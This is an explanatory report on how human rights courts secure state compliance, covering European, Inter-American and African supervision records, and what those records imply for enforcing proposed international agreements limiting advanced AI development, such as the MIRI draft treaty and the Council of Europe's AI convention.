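# What human rights court compliance records imply for enforcing international AI agreements

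## How human rights courts work and who carries out their judgments

A human rights court is an international court that rules on whether a state has broken a human rights treaty. There are three regional courts, in Europe, the Americas and Africa, and for decades states have obeyed some of their rulings and defied others. That record is relevant to what would make a state return to compliance after breaking or leaving an international agreement that limits the development of advanced AI (an "AI agreement" from here on).

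Most international AI agreements are still proposals, so we can't yet look up how well they are enforced. Human rights courts are a reasonable place to start because their judges order governments to change what they do inside their own borders, and no world government can force those that refuse to comply.

### A European judgment, from ruling to closure

The European Court of Human Rights sits in Strasbourg and belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. People who believe that a member state has violated their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights can apply directly to the court once they have tried the national courts.

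Suppose police tap a journalist's telephone under a law that sets them almost no limits. The journalist loses in the national courts and applies to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where a chamber of seven judges finds a violation of the right to private life. The state does not have to act until the judgment is final. The glossary of the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions of the European Court* (2026) explains that a chamber judgment becomes final three months after delivery, or at once if both sides say they will not ask the Grand Chamber, the court's highest bench, to rehear the case. If either side does ask, the judgment cannot become final until the Grand Chamber responds.

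Final judgments are binding. Under Article 46 of the Convention, which the Council of Europe's *The supervision process* reproduces in full, states "undertake to abide by the final judgment" in any case to which they are parties. The same article makes the Committee of Ministers, not the court, responsible for supervising compliance. The committee consists of the foreign ministers of the 46 member states or their permanent representatives in Strasbourg, so governments judge whether another government has complied, and the government that lost the case has a seat. A secretariat, the Department for the Execution of Judgments, does the daily work.

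If the court has awarded the journalist "just satisfaction", a sum that can cover financial loss, distress and legal costs, the state normally has three months from the day the judgment becomes final to pay it, and owes interest if it pays late. Within six months of the same day, the state should also send the Committee an action plan, a document that sets out what it has done and means to do, with a timetable. According to a Council of Europe guide, the Committee made action plans part of its working methods in 2004 and set the six-month limit in 2009. A state that misses this limit gets a reminder letter.

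The state writes the plan itself. Strasbourg judges usually say what went wrong and leave the government a good deal of freedom over how to put it right, though they sometimes recommend particular steps. The plan has to deal with two kinds of remedy:

- *Individual measures* repair the harm to the person who complained. Here the state would pay the award and destroy the recordings. In other cases it might reopen an unfair trial or revoke an expulsion order that would have sent someone to be tortured.
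- *General measures* stop the same violation from happening to other people. Here parliament would have to pass a law limiting when police may listen in. Elsewhere a general measure might mean refurbishing a prison or hiring staff. Where national judges already apply Strasbourg rulings directly, publishing and translating the judgment is often enough.

Meanwhile the Committee classifies the case. If the journalist's case is the first to reveal the gap in the wiretapping law, it is a *leading case*. If ten more people win on the same ground, theirs are *repetitive cases*, and the Committee usually groups them with the first. Repetitive cases can greatly affect case counts, because one unreformed law can leave a state with many open cases, most of which a single new statute can close.

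The Committee also decides how closely to supervise each case. Under standard supervision, the default since 2011, it checks that the state has filed an adequate plan and leaves most of the follow-up to the Department. It reserves enhanced supervision for cases that need urgent individual measures, cases that expose major structural or complex problems, and disputes between states. In some structural cases, the court gives firmer instructions through a *pilot judgment*, which identifies a systemic problem and can name specific remedies and set a deadline for them.

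The journalist may also write to the Committee about the money and the recordings, and civil society organisations and national human rights institutions may report on whether the police have changed their habits. Without this information, the Committee would depend heavily on the losing state's description of its own conduct.

When the government believes it has finished, it files an action report. If the Committee agrees, it adopts a final resolution and closes the case. Supervision has no time limit, so unresolved cases stay open. The Council of Europe's *Implementing European Court of Human Rights judgments* notes that Russia must still carry out the judgments under supervision, even though the organisation excluded it in 2022. If a state flatly refuses to comply, the Committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to start infringement proceedings, which send the case back to the court.

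### The Inter-American Court supervises its own orders

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights belongs to the system of the Organization of American States (OAS). It has seven judges and no equivalent of the Committee of Ministers. The OAS's *American Convention on Human Rights* allows only states and the Inter-American Commission, a separate body that examines complaints first, to bring cases, so individuals cannot go to the court directly. The state concerned must also have accepted the court's jurisdiction, which is not automatic when a state joins the treaty.

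States that have joined undertake to comply with judgments against them. The Convention does not explicitly empower the court to monitor whether they do, so the judges developed that power themselves. *Oversight Hearings, Stakeholder Engagement, and Compliance in the Inter-American Court* (Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa, 2024) traces it to the court's first decision, *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras*, in which the judges declared that they would supervise the award of damages and keep the case open until Honduras had paid in full. The court has continued to keep cases open to supervise compliance.

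They also tend to order far more than their European colleagues. Almost every judgment contains several reparation measures, such as paying compensation, searching for the remains of people who disappeared, prosecuting those responsible, and "guarantees of non-repetition", which correspond roughly to general measures in Europe. The state generally has a year to send its first report. Further reports follow at intervals of six months to more than a year, and the victims' lawyers and the Commission can respond to each one. The court then issues a resolution that marks each measure as pending, partially complied with or fully complied with.

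Over the years the judges of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have added hearings, a monitoring unit (since 2015) and visits to the country concerned. The visits require the state's consent, and the court's *Annual Report 2024* lists twelve states that have given it. In extreme cases the court can report a state to the OAS General Assembly, where the other member governments are represented.

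Judges who wrote an order are well placed to say whether a state has complied with it, and the measure-by-measure record is much more detailed than anything the European system routinely publishes. But the judges lack the political influence of a committee of foreign ministers that meets every quarter with the losing government present.

### The African Court depends on permission to sue

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights is the youngest of the three; its first judges took office in 2006. It has eleven judges and sits in Arusha, Tanzania. By July 2026, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had joined the protocol that created the court, according to Amnesty International's *20 Years of the African Court* (2026).

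Even if a state has joined the court, Article 34(6) of the Organization of African Unity's *Protocol to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights* bars individuals and non-governmental organisations from suing it there unless it has made a separate declaration accepting such cases. Twelve states have made the declaration and five have withdrawn it, leaving Burkina Faso, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi, Mali and Niger. The court has ruled that a withdrawal takes effect only after a year's notice and does not affect pending cases. Tunisia is the most recent state to withdraw, and allAfrica reports that individuals could no longer bring new cases directly against it after 7 March 2026.

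The African Commission, member states and African intergovernmental organisations may also bring cases, but they hardly ever have. Amnesty International counts three referrals by the Commission, all between 2011 and 2013, and one case from a state. A government that withdraws its declaration can therefore remain a party to the protocol, still bound by all its duties, and in practice face little risk of being taken to court.

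Under the article, a state "shall" make the declaration, which Amnesty International reads as an obligation without a deadline. In 2016, however, the court held that making the declaration is optional and that a state may therefore withdraw it. Tardzenyuy (2026), in *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power*, thinks the design was bound to fail because it lets the governments that would be held accountable decide whether to opt in. He concedes that the other two systems also began with optional jurisdiction. Europe has since made jurisdiction compulsory. In the Americas a state can still decline the court's jurisdiction, but since 2001 the Commission has had to presume that an unresolved case against a state that has accepted it should go to the court.

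Of the three systems, the African one has the strongest treaty wording on carrying out judgments but the weakest monitoring. Under its protocol, states undertake to comply "within the time stipulated by the Court and to guarantee its execution". The protocol assigns monitoring to a council of ministers, now the African Union's Executive Council, and requires the court to name non-complying states in its annual report. The court submitted a draft framework for reporting and monitoring in February 2019. The Executive Council sent it to a technical committee, which had not finished reviewing it seven years later.

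### What none of the courts can do

No human rights court has police or can seize a state's assets or change national law. Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa write that international courts command states to act "without much leverage", and that monitoring is the courts' main instrument for securing compliance.

The American Convention comes closest to an exception. It allows a victim to enforce the compensation part of a judgment, but only through the country's own procedure for collecting debts from the state, which national courts and officials carry out.

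Two judgments of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, both final and binding, had different results because the court cannot change national laws itself and depends on governments to do so. In 2014 it ordered Burkina Faso to stop punishing defamation with prison, after a newspaper editor, Lohé Issa Konaté, had received a one-year sentence. Burkina Faso decriminalised defamation. In 2019 the court found that Tanzania's mandatory death penalty for murder violated the right to life, but Amnesty International reports that the penalty remains in law.

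### Compliance, closure and effectiveness

*Compliance* means that the state has done what the judgment requires. If the government in the wiretapping case pays the journalist and destroys the recordings but never reforms the law, that is *partial compliance*. This form of it is fairly typical and would be easy to mistake for success, since the journalist has nothing left to ask for.

*Closure* is the supervising body's decision that a judgment needs no further action. Researchers often use it to measure compliance in Europe because it leaves a dated public record, but it doesn't always match what a government has done. The Committee might close the wiretapping case when parliament passes a good statute, which the police might then ignore. Or the government might do everything required by spring but not receive the resolution until winter. The Committee can also close some cases in a group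 while the rest stay open, which it calls partial closure.

A closed case means something slightly different in the Americas, where the Inter-American Court closes a case only after finding that the state has fully carried out every measure ordered. A case stays open whether the state has carried out eight of nine measures or none. Comparing the share of closed cases in the two systems would therefore be unfair to states in the Americas, which usually face longer lists of measures.

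*Effectiveness* refers to whether the violations became rarer. A state can comply with a narrow order and change very little, and Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa accept that human rights rulings may have significant effects even where the state has not complied. An AI agreement would have the same gap between compliance and effectiveness. A government could file every report on time while the development the agreement was meant to restrain continued somewhere the inspectors did not look.

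A case can therefore be pending without the state having defied the court. In Europe, "pending" means only that the Committee is still supervising the case. This includes a judgment from last month whose action plan is not yet due, a half-finished prison reform, and Ukrainian cases in which, as the Council of Europe reports, the war has made it hard to find applicants in order to pay them. It also includes *Kavala v. Türkiye*, in which the Committee holds that Türkiye will remain in serious breach until it releases Kavala. The Inter-American list is just as mixed. Some cases await only one difficult measure, such as finding a body, while the court has reported others to the General Assembly. In Africa, states have rarely told the court what they have done, so an empty file could mean that a state refused to comply or that it made a reform nobody reported.

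## What enforcement the proposed AI agreements provide

A human rights case usually begins when a person says that a state has wronged them. A secret AI training run might harm no identifiable person for years, so an AI agreement would need someone to look for breaches before anyone could rule on them. It would also need someone to judge the evidence, and a reason for a government found in breach to comply.

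One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen treaty articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They leave many details to unwritten annexes, call their numbers guesses, and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

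### The limits on training

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs improve. The amount of arithmetic this takes is countable, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of these operations. The draft divides new training runs into three bands:

- *Above 10^24 operations* (a one followed by 24 zeros), states must prohibit training.
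- *Between 10^22 and 10^24*, a state must report each run in advance and provide the code and supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present in the building, must both approve the run in writing.
- *Below 10^22*, developers need no permission.

A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 threshold by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall the downloaded copies, but they could stop people from modifying them heavily.

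The ban would immediately constrain AI development. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit.

Inspectors can count operations only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. The limit also fits the thresholds for monitoring and prohibition. Under realistic but favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of that size could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

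Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compliance with a numerical limit on training size is easier to judge than whether a wiretapping law respects private life, which lawyers can dispute for years, because the size of a training run is a question of fact. Settling that question still requires access to information about the run.

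But the same number of operations produces more capable AI every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. At those rates, a run of 10^24 operations would after two years match an earlier run nine or thirty-six times its size. The draft therefore allows for quick changes to the thresholds and restricts research that would make training more efficient. The research restriction looks much harder to enforce because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a new method might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, while a large training run needs a building full of chips.

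Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compared several other proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds that differ ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 operations in a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil to 10^25 in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Exceeding the threshold brings a ban in some proposals and only closer oversight in others.

These duties fall on states, but private companies do much of the training, so each government would first have to enforce the agreement at home. Article IX of the MIRI draft requires each state to have an agency that can penalise researchers and organisations for forbidden research. Human rights judgments also depend on national officials to carry them out.

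### Who would watch and who would decide

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy and approve inspections of suspected sites. It would also oversee the Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists under a Director-General whom the Council would appoint and could dismiss. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body. In an urgent case, the Director-General could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

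Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of where power lies. They argue that no AI agreement could work without both countries and that a small Council can adapt the rules more quickly. Other states could join the Council later, though under a consensus rule each new member would have a veto.

Much of the fact-finding wouldn't need a vote. States would accept continuous checks in declared facilities, possibly through resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use. They would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance. People who reported hidden chips or forbidden training would get legal protection, and other member states would offer them asylum.

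The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. The draft does not require the body to do the same for the other parties. A smaller state that suspected its neighbour of breaking the agreement would depend on its own intelligence services and on whatever the two powers chose to share.

### How a complaint would proceed

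Suppose American analysts notice a building that uses as much electricity as a large data centre but does not appear in any register. The building is in a country that has joined the agreement but has no seat on the Council. Under Article XI, the United States would notify that country's government and share its concern with the Director-General and the Council. The government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the models for the article, allows ten days for an answer, but Scher and colleagues think even five might be too long.

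If the explanation did not satisfy Washington, it could ask the Council for help. The Council could have the technical body gather documents or hold closed technical sessions. It could also order a challenge inspection under Article X, which is a short-notice visit to a site where someone has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from a party could watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it. Operators would struggle to move a data centre within a day, but they could delete a lot of evidence.

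Article X also protects the inspected state. Its government must approve the members of the inspection team, and the inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

These deadlines are very short by the standards of international supervision. A state that loses in Strasbourg has six months just to file its action plan. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is quick enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but the draft's deadlines apply only to the accused government. The Council has no deadline for deciding whether to order an inspection or whether a breach has occurred.

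### Whether an accused Council member could block an inspection

If the same building were in China, the procedure could stop at the request for an inspection. Article X, paragraph 3(b), requires "approval by consensus of the Executive Council" for every challenge inspection, and China is one of the Council's two members. Under Article III, a proposal without consensus fails. Articles III, X and XI do not require an accused member to abstain. China could therefore block the inspection by withholding its agreement, and the United States could do the same for a building in Nevada.

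Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but does not define the word. If a finding of violation counts as proactive, as seems likely, the Council could never find either of its members in breach without that member's consent.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty, unlike their proposal, puts the burden on those who want to stop an inspection. Under its Article IX, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accusing nor the accused state can vote. The Committee of Ministers can also start infringement proceedings without the consent of the government it supervises.

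The chemical weapons rule would not work well in a Council of two. If one member accused the other, nobody would be left to vote, so every American accusation would automatically open a Chinese site to inspection, and vice versa. A larger Council would solve that problem, but smaller states would then decide who enters the two powers' data centres, and the powers might well refuse to sign on those terms.

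The veto does less damage at declared facilities, where foreign inspectors could already be inside. It matters most for a hidden site, the case challenge inspections are meant to resolve. A refusal would look suspicious but prove nothing, since armed forces and intelligence agencies have ordinary reasons to keep foreigners out of data centres that have nothing to do with AI. The United States would still have its satellites and informants, but it would lack an agreed finding that other governments could act on.

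### What the Council could do about a breach

If the Council did find a violation, Article XI would allow it to require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that other parties take "protective actions".

A defiant state could ignore an order to accept monitors or surrender chips, unless the chips contained remote off-switches, which Article VII permits. Like a human rights court, the Council would have no police or army of its own. Sanctions and protective actions would depend on other governments being willing to impose them, and in a Council of two, the governments most able to do so would be the ones that had voted.

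The European and Inter-American systems at least keep a case open until the supervising body is satisfied that the state has complied. The MIRI draft has no comparable procedure to keep checking whether a state has carried out the Council's orders. The technical body's routine monitoring might serve this purpose for a declared facility.

### Protective actions and the use of force

Most of the draft's deterrent power comes from Article XII. It allows any party to take protective actions against a state or other actor if there is credible evidence that the actor is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips, and using military force to disable or destroy AI hardware. Parties do not need the Council's permission to take them.

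Under a definition in Article II, anyone who exceeds the compute thresholds for training without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. On paper, a single forbidden training run would therefore be enough to trigger Article XII, whatever the developer intended.

Scher and colleagues limit the clause by making force a last resort. Outside emergencies, a state must first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and must not be a pretext for changing a government or taking territory. The acting state must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate against actions that meet these conditions.

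The Council reviews each action afterwards and can respond if it finds the action unjustified. The consensus rule applies to these reviews too, so if the United States bombed a data centre on weak evidence, the Council could probably condemn the attack only with American agreement.

The clause also covers non-parties, including states that have left the agreement. A treaty does not normally bind a state that never accepted it, so a non-party has made no promise to limit its training or to refrain from retaliating. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed and scale of the danger could justify acting first. Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed whether it permits any pre-emptive force. Few governments are likely to accept that training a model amounts to an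 armed attack.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to cooperate with weapons inspectors. They caution that precedent shows a measure is possible, not that it will work. The targets were also much weaker than their attackers. These cases are not evidence that the United States would bomb a data centre in China, or that China would bomb one in the United States, when each could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

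The draft is therefore quite severe towards small and middling states, which have no veto and could face sanctions or worse from two superpowers acting together. It provides surveillance of the superpowers and a complaint procedure that either can stall, but little else short of the threat of a very dangerous confrontation. Scher and colleagues might reply that this threat would exist even without the agreement, since no treaty can prevent a state from acting to protect itself, and that writing it down at least lets everyone know what would provoke a confrontation.

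### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

After their review, Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, set out as a list of recommended provisions without full treaty text. Developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, remained convinced that the models posed no unacceptable risk. The institutes would set the threshold and test models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused.

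Accredited private firms could audit developers' security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used, and authorities would track chips through sales records and customs data. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would be effective only if the United States and China took part.

A national institute may find it awkward to stop a project its own government wants. Foreign institutes could not always check its work, because the most sensitive tests require security clearance and deep access to the model. Scholefield and colleagues report the view that institutes may be able to run such tests only on models from their own jurisdiction and would therefore have to recognise one another's results. They suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion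 between states. But states "will bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions".

The recommendations include no penalty for a state that lets a dangerous project continue. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues describe a possible penalty, taken from a separate proposal by Trager and colleagues. An international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A country that lost its certificate would lose customers without a new vote on sanctions. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade as one of the most promising incentives for joining an agreement, but they don't include it in their own list of provisions.

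### The Framework Convention on AI

One international AI treaty already exists, at least on paper. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law.

The convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories, including all G7 members, and one ratification. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, according to a Council of Europe notice (2026). The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), showed the same position in late October, when the United States had signed but not ratified and China had done neither. The convention needs five ratifications to enter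 into force, including three by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing.

Even in force, the convention would hardly touch the activities that the MIRI draft is meant to stop. Article 3 of the text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published, contains three broad exemptions:

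- A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although they must still comply with international human rights law.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use fall outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Matters of national defence are excluded entirely.

The convention would generally not apply to a company that trained a model of any size, as long as it kept the model inside the laboratory and tested it harmlessly. Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's main obligations to private companies, as Norway has chosen to do, or to take "other appropriate measures", which Ukraine has chosen.

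A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of member governments, would oversee the Council of Europe's AI convention. It could discuss problems and make recommendations, but it is not a court and cannot punish a state. The European Court of Human Rights could still hear a complaint that a government's use of AI had violated someone's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The size of a training run would not by itself be grounds for such a complaint.

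### What exists as of December 2026

The political announcements of autumn 2026 are newer and weaker than any of these texts. The White House Accord of 29 September is between the US government and six American technology companies, so it binds no other state. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls the signatories' promises "morally binding", and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirms that they create no legally binding rules.

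The White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). On 3 December it announced that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot, but the reports mention no penalty for missing it.

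The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but they have published no limit on AI development that either could accuse the other of breaking. After a September summit, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be useful in a crisis. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

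Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). States that ignore his request break no obligation.

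The table sets the proposals beside the instruments and announcements that exist.

| Instrument and status | Obligation | Fact-finder | Decision-maker | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (proposal, 2025) | Ban training above 10^24 operations; report and monitor it above 10^22; declare large chip clusters | Technical body, US and Chinese verification efforts, other states' intelligence, whistleblowers | US-China Executive Council, by consensus; any single party for protective actions | Extra restrictions, loss of hardware, sanctions; force as a last resort |
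| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (proposal, 2025) | Audit models above a compute threshold; pause those with unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes, accredited auditors, possibly international inspectors | AI safety institutes judge the risk; states enforce the pause | None named for states |
| Framework Convention on AI (signed, not in force) | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with exemptions for security, defence and most pre-release research | The parties themselves, under a follow-up mechanism | Conference of the Parties, which can only recommend | None |
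| White House Accord (voluntary, September 2026) | Companies adopt internal controls, audits and board oversight | Company staff and outside auditors | Company boards | None reported |
| US-China dialogue (announced September 2026) | Talks and a channel for AI incidents; no published limits on development | None announced | The two governments | None announced |
| Paris Call (voluntary declaration, November 2026) | Outside testing "where appropriate"; alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers and the signatories | None reported | None reported |
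| UN Secretary-General's call (November 2026) | None yet; asks states to agree on a framework within a year | Independent oversight, still to be designed | States, if they negotiate | None |

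## How long compliance takes, and for which kinds of order

Nineteen annual reports cover what states did after losing cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and the latest is detailed enough to estimate how long compliance takes. Half of leading cases take more than about four and a half years, and the difficult ones take at least twice as long. In the Americas, states almost never fully carry out some kinds of order.

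### The European record in 2025

The Committee of Ministers closed 194 leading cases in 2025, up from 161 the year before, according to the Council of Europe, which now counts Russia's cases separately. Fifty-six of the 194 cases had taken less than two years, 53 between two and five years, and 85 more than five. Another 1,162 leading cases were still open at the end of the year, and 526 of them were more than five years old.

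Cases under enhanced supervision, the track for urgent and structural problems, took much longer to close. The Committee closed 27 of them, the most since 2018. All took at least two years, and 23 took more than five. That left 361 open, up from 251 at the end of 2019.

In 2025, the Committee closed ten more leading cases than it received, yet the number of open leading cases rose by 13. The number of open repetitive cases fell by more than the closures explain, so the Committee probably reclassified some repetitive cases as leading ones.

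Implementation has also slowed inside the European Union, whose members include most of the states with good records. *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied*, by the European Implementation Network and Democracy Reporting International, puts the average implementation time for leading judgments against EU states at five years and four months at the end of 2024, up from four years and four months in the first edition, in 2021.

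### Estimating the wait for a new case

More than half of the leading cases closed in 2025 had taken less than five years, but this figure makes the system look quicker than it is because it leaves out cases that are still open. If a state loses ten cases on the same day, deals with five within two years and ignores the rest, the average for its closed cases will stay below two years however long it ignores the others. Looking only at open cases makes the system seem slower than it is, because quick cases leave the list early while neglected ones are counted again every December.

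A better estimate uses both groups. It starts with the share of cases open at any time in the year that the Committee closed during that year:

- *All leading cases:* 194 closed and 1,162 stayed open, so 1,356 were open at some point. 194 ÷ 1,356 = 14.3%.
- *Leading cases under enhanced supervision:* 27 closed and 361 stayed open, which makes 388. 27 ÷ 388 = 7.0%.

If the same share *r* of open cases closed every year, the share still open after *t* years would be (1 − *r*)^*t*. The median wait would then be ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *r*) years, which is about 4.5 years for all leading cases and 9.6 years for those under enhanced supervision.

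If 14.3% of cases closed each year, about 51% of the judgments from the past ten years would still be open. As a rough check, the European Implementation Network found that 45.7% were still open, counting only EU states.

A constant rate is only an approximation, because closures vary from year to year, especially on the enhanced track, where the numbers are small. The same calculation gives medians of 5.3 years overall and 16.3 years on the enhanced track for 2024, and 4.6 and about 14 years for 2021 to 2025 combined. The overall estimate is therefore fairly stable, but 9.6 years is probably too optimistic for a difficult case.

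The closure rate also rises as a case ages. Under enhanced supervision in 2025, the Committee closed no cases less than two years old, about 5% of those between two and five years old, and 10% of the older ones. Closure seems nearly impossible in the early years of a difficult case, which a constant rate does not reflect. Averaging the two tracks also obscures the higher closure rate under standard supervision, which was 17.8% and implies a median time to closure of about 3.5 years.

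Finally, the calculation counts a case that arrived in December as open all year. Dividing by the average number of open cases instead lowers the 2025 medians to about 4.1 and 9.1 years. All these figures measure time to closure, not time to compliance.

### Counting orders instead of cases

A European leading case normally stays open until the state has done everything required, so its closing date doesn't show whether a payment or a new law caused the delay. The Inter-American Court records compliance with each measure separately, so delays can be traced to particular measures. *Compliance with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and colleagues, 2019) uses these records to follow 1,782 measures from all 238 cases the court decided between 1989 and 2018. States had fully complied with only about a third of the measures.

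Pérez-Liñán and colleagues show that counting how many orders states have carried out by a given date, as earlier researchers mostly did, can be misleading. By the end of 2010, states had fully complied with 30% of the measures the court had ordered. Leaving out the orders from the last three years of that period raises the figure to 41%, even though governments' behavior is the same.

They therefore divided the life of each measure into years and estimated the chance that the court would declare compliance in any given year. The expected wait is the inverse of that chance, so a 10% chance each year means a wait of ten years. On average, the chance of full compliance was about 9% a year, or an expected wait of about 11 years. A few very slow measures can raise this mean a great deal. The same calculation would give seven years for Europe's 14.3%, though a European case may contain several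 measures.

| Type of order | Expected years to some compliance | Expected years to full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying the court's fund for victims | 4 | 4 |
| Paying legal costs | 5 | 6 |
| Compensation | 5 | 7 |
| Satisfaction, such as a public apology | 6 | 7 |
| Restitution, such as giving back a job | 10 | 13 |
| Guarantees of non-repetition, such as a new law | 15 | 24 |
| Rehabilitation, such as medical care | 20 | 38 |
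| Investigation and prosecution | 25 | 80 |

An estimated wait of 80 years means that the chance of full compliance is little more than 1% a year, which Pérez-Liñán and colleagues regard as too low to estimate precisely. The longest estimates are therefore not forecasts, and nobody has observed an 80-year wait, since the court issued its first ruling in 1989. The result for rehabilitation is odd, because few governments object in principle to paying for a victim's therapy. Perhaps the court has no obvious point at which to declare the order complete when treatment may last for life.

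States were most likely to comply in the third year after a ruling, when the chance of full compliance reached about 18%. By the tenth year it had fallen to about 8%. States are therefore less likely to carry out an order they have ignored for five years than a new one. Part of the decline must come from states carrying out the easy orders first, which leaves the hard ones pending.

Since 2000, the Inter-American Court has typically ordered about eight measures per case, and a case stays open until the state has carried out all of them. By the end of 2012, states had fully complied in only 17 of 153 cases, according to *Do States comply with the compulsory judgments of the Inter-American Court* (Gonzalez-Salzberg, 2014). He cautions against reading this as indifference, since states had carried out at least part of the court's orders in most of the cases.

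### Payments

Payments are the easiest remedy for a court to order and among the quickest for a state to carry out, because the court sets the sum and one ministry can usually pay it without asking parliament. In 2025 the Committee registered 599 payments made within the usual three-month deadline and 232 made after it, so 72% were on time.

The true share could be lower. At the end of the year the Committee was still waiting for confirmation of payment in 1,066 cases, and in 691 of them the deadline had passed more than six months earlier. Nearly half of those 691 were against Ukraine, which has had trouble finding applicants during the war. Some of the money may have reached applicants without anyone telling the Committee.

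*The Price of Justice* (Haglund and Parente, 2025) followed 407 orders to pay damages in the Americas, from judgments between 1989 and 2019. By December 2023, states had paid 62.7% in full and 13.5% in part, and had not complied with the remaining 23.8%. The quickest full payment took two months and the slowest took 21 years. Haglund and Parente also looked up the year of each payment and found that the court's monitoring reports came 1.74 years later on average. The waits for compensation in the table above are based on the dates of the court's resolutions, so they are somewhat too long.

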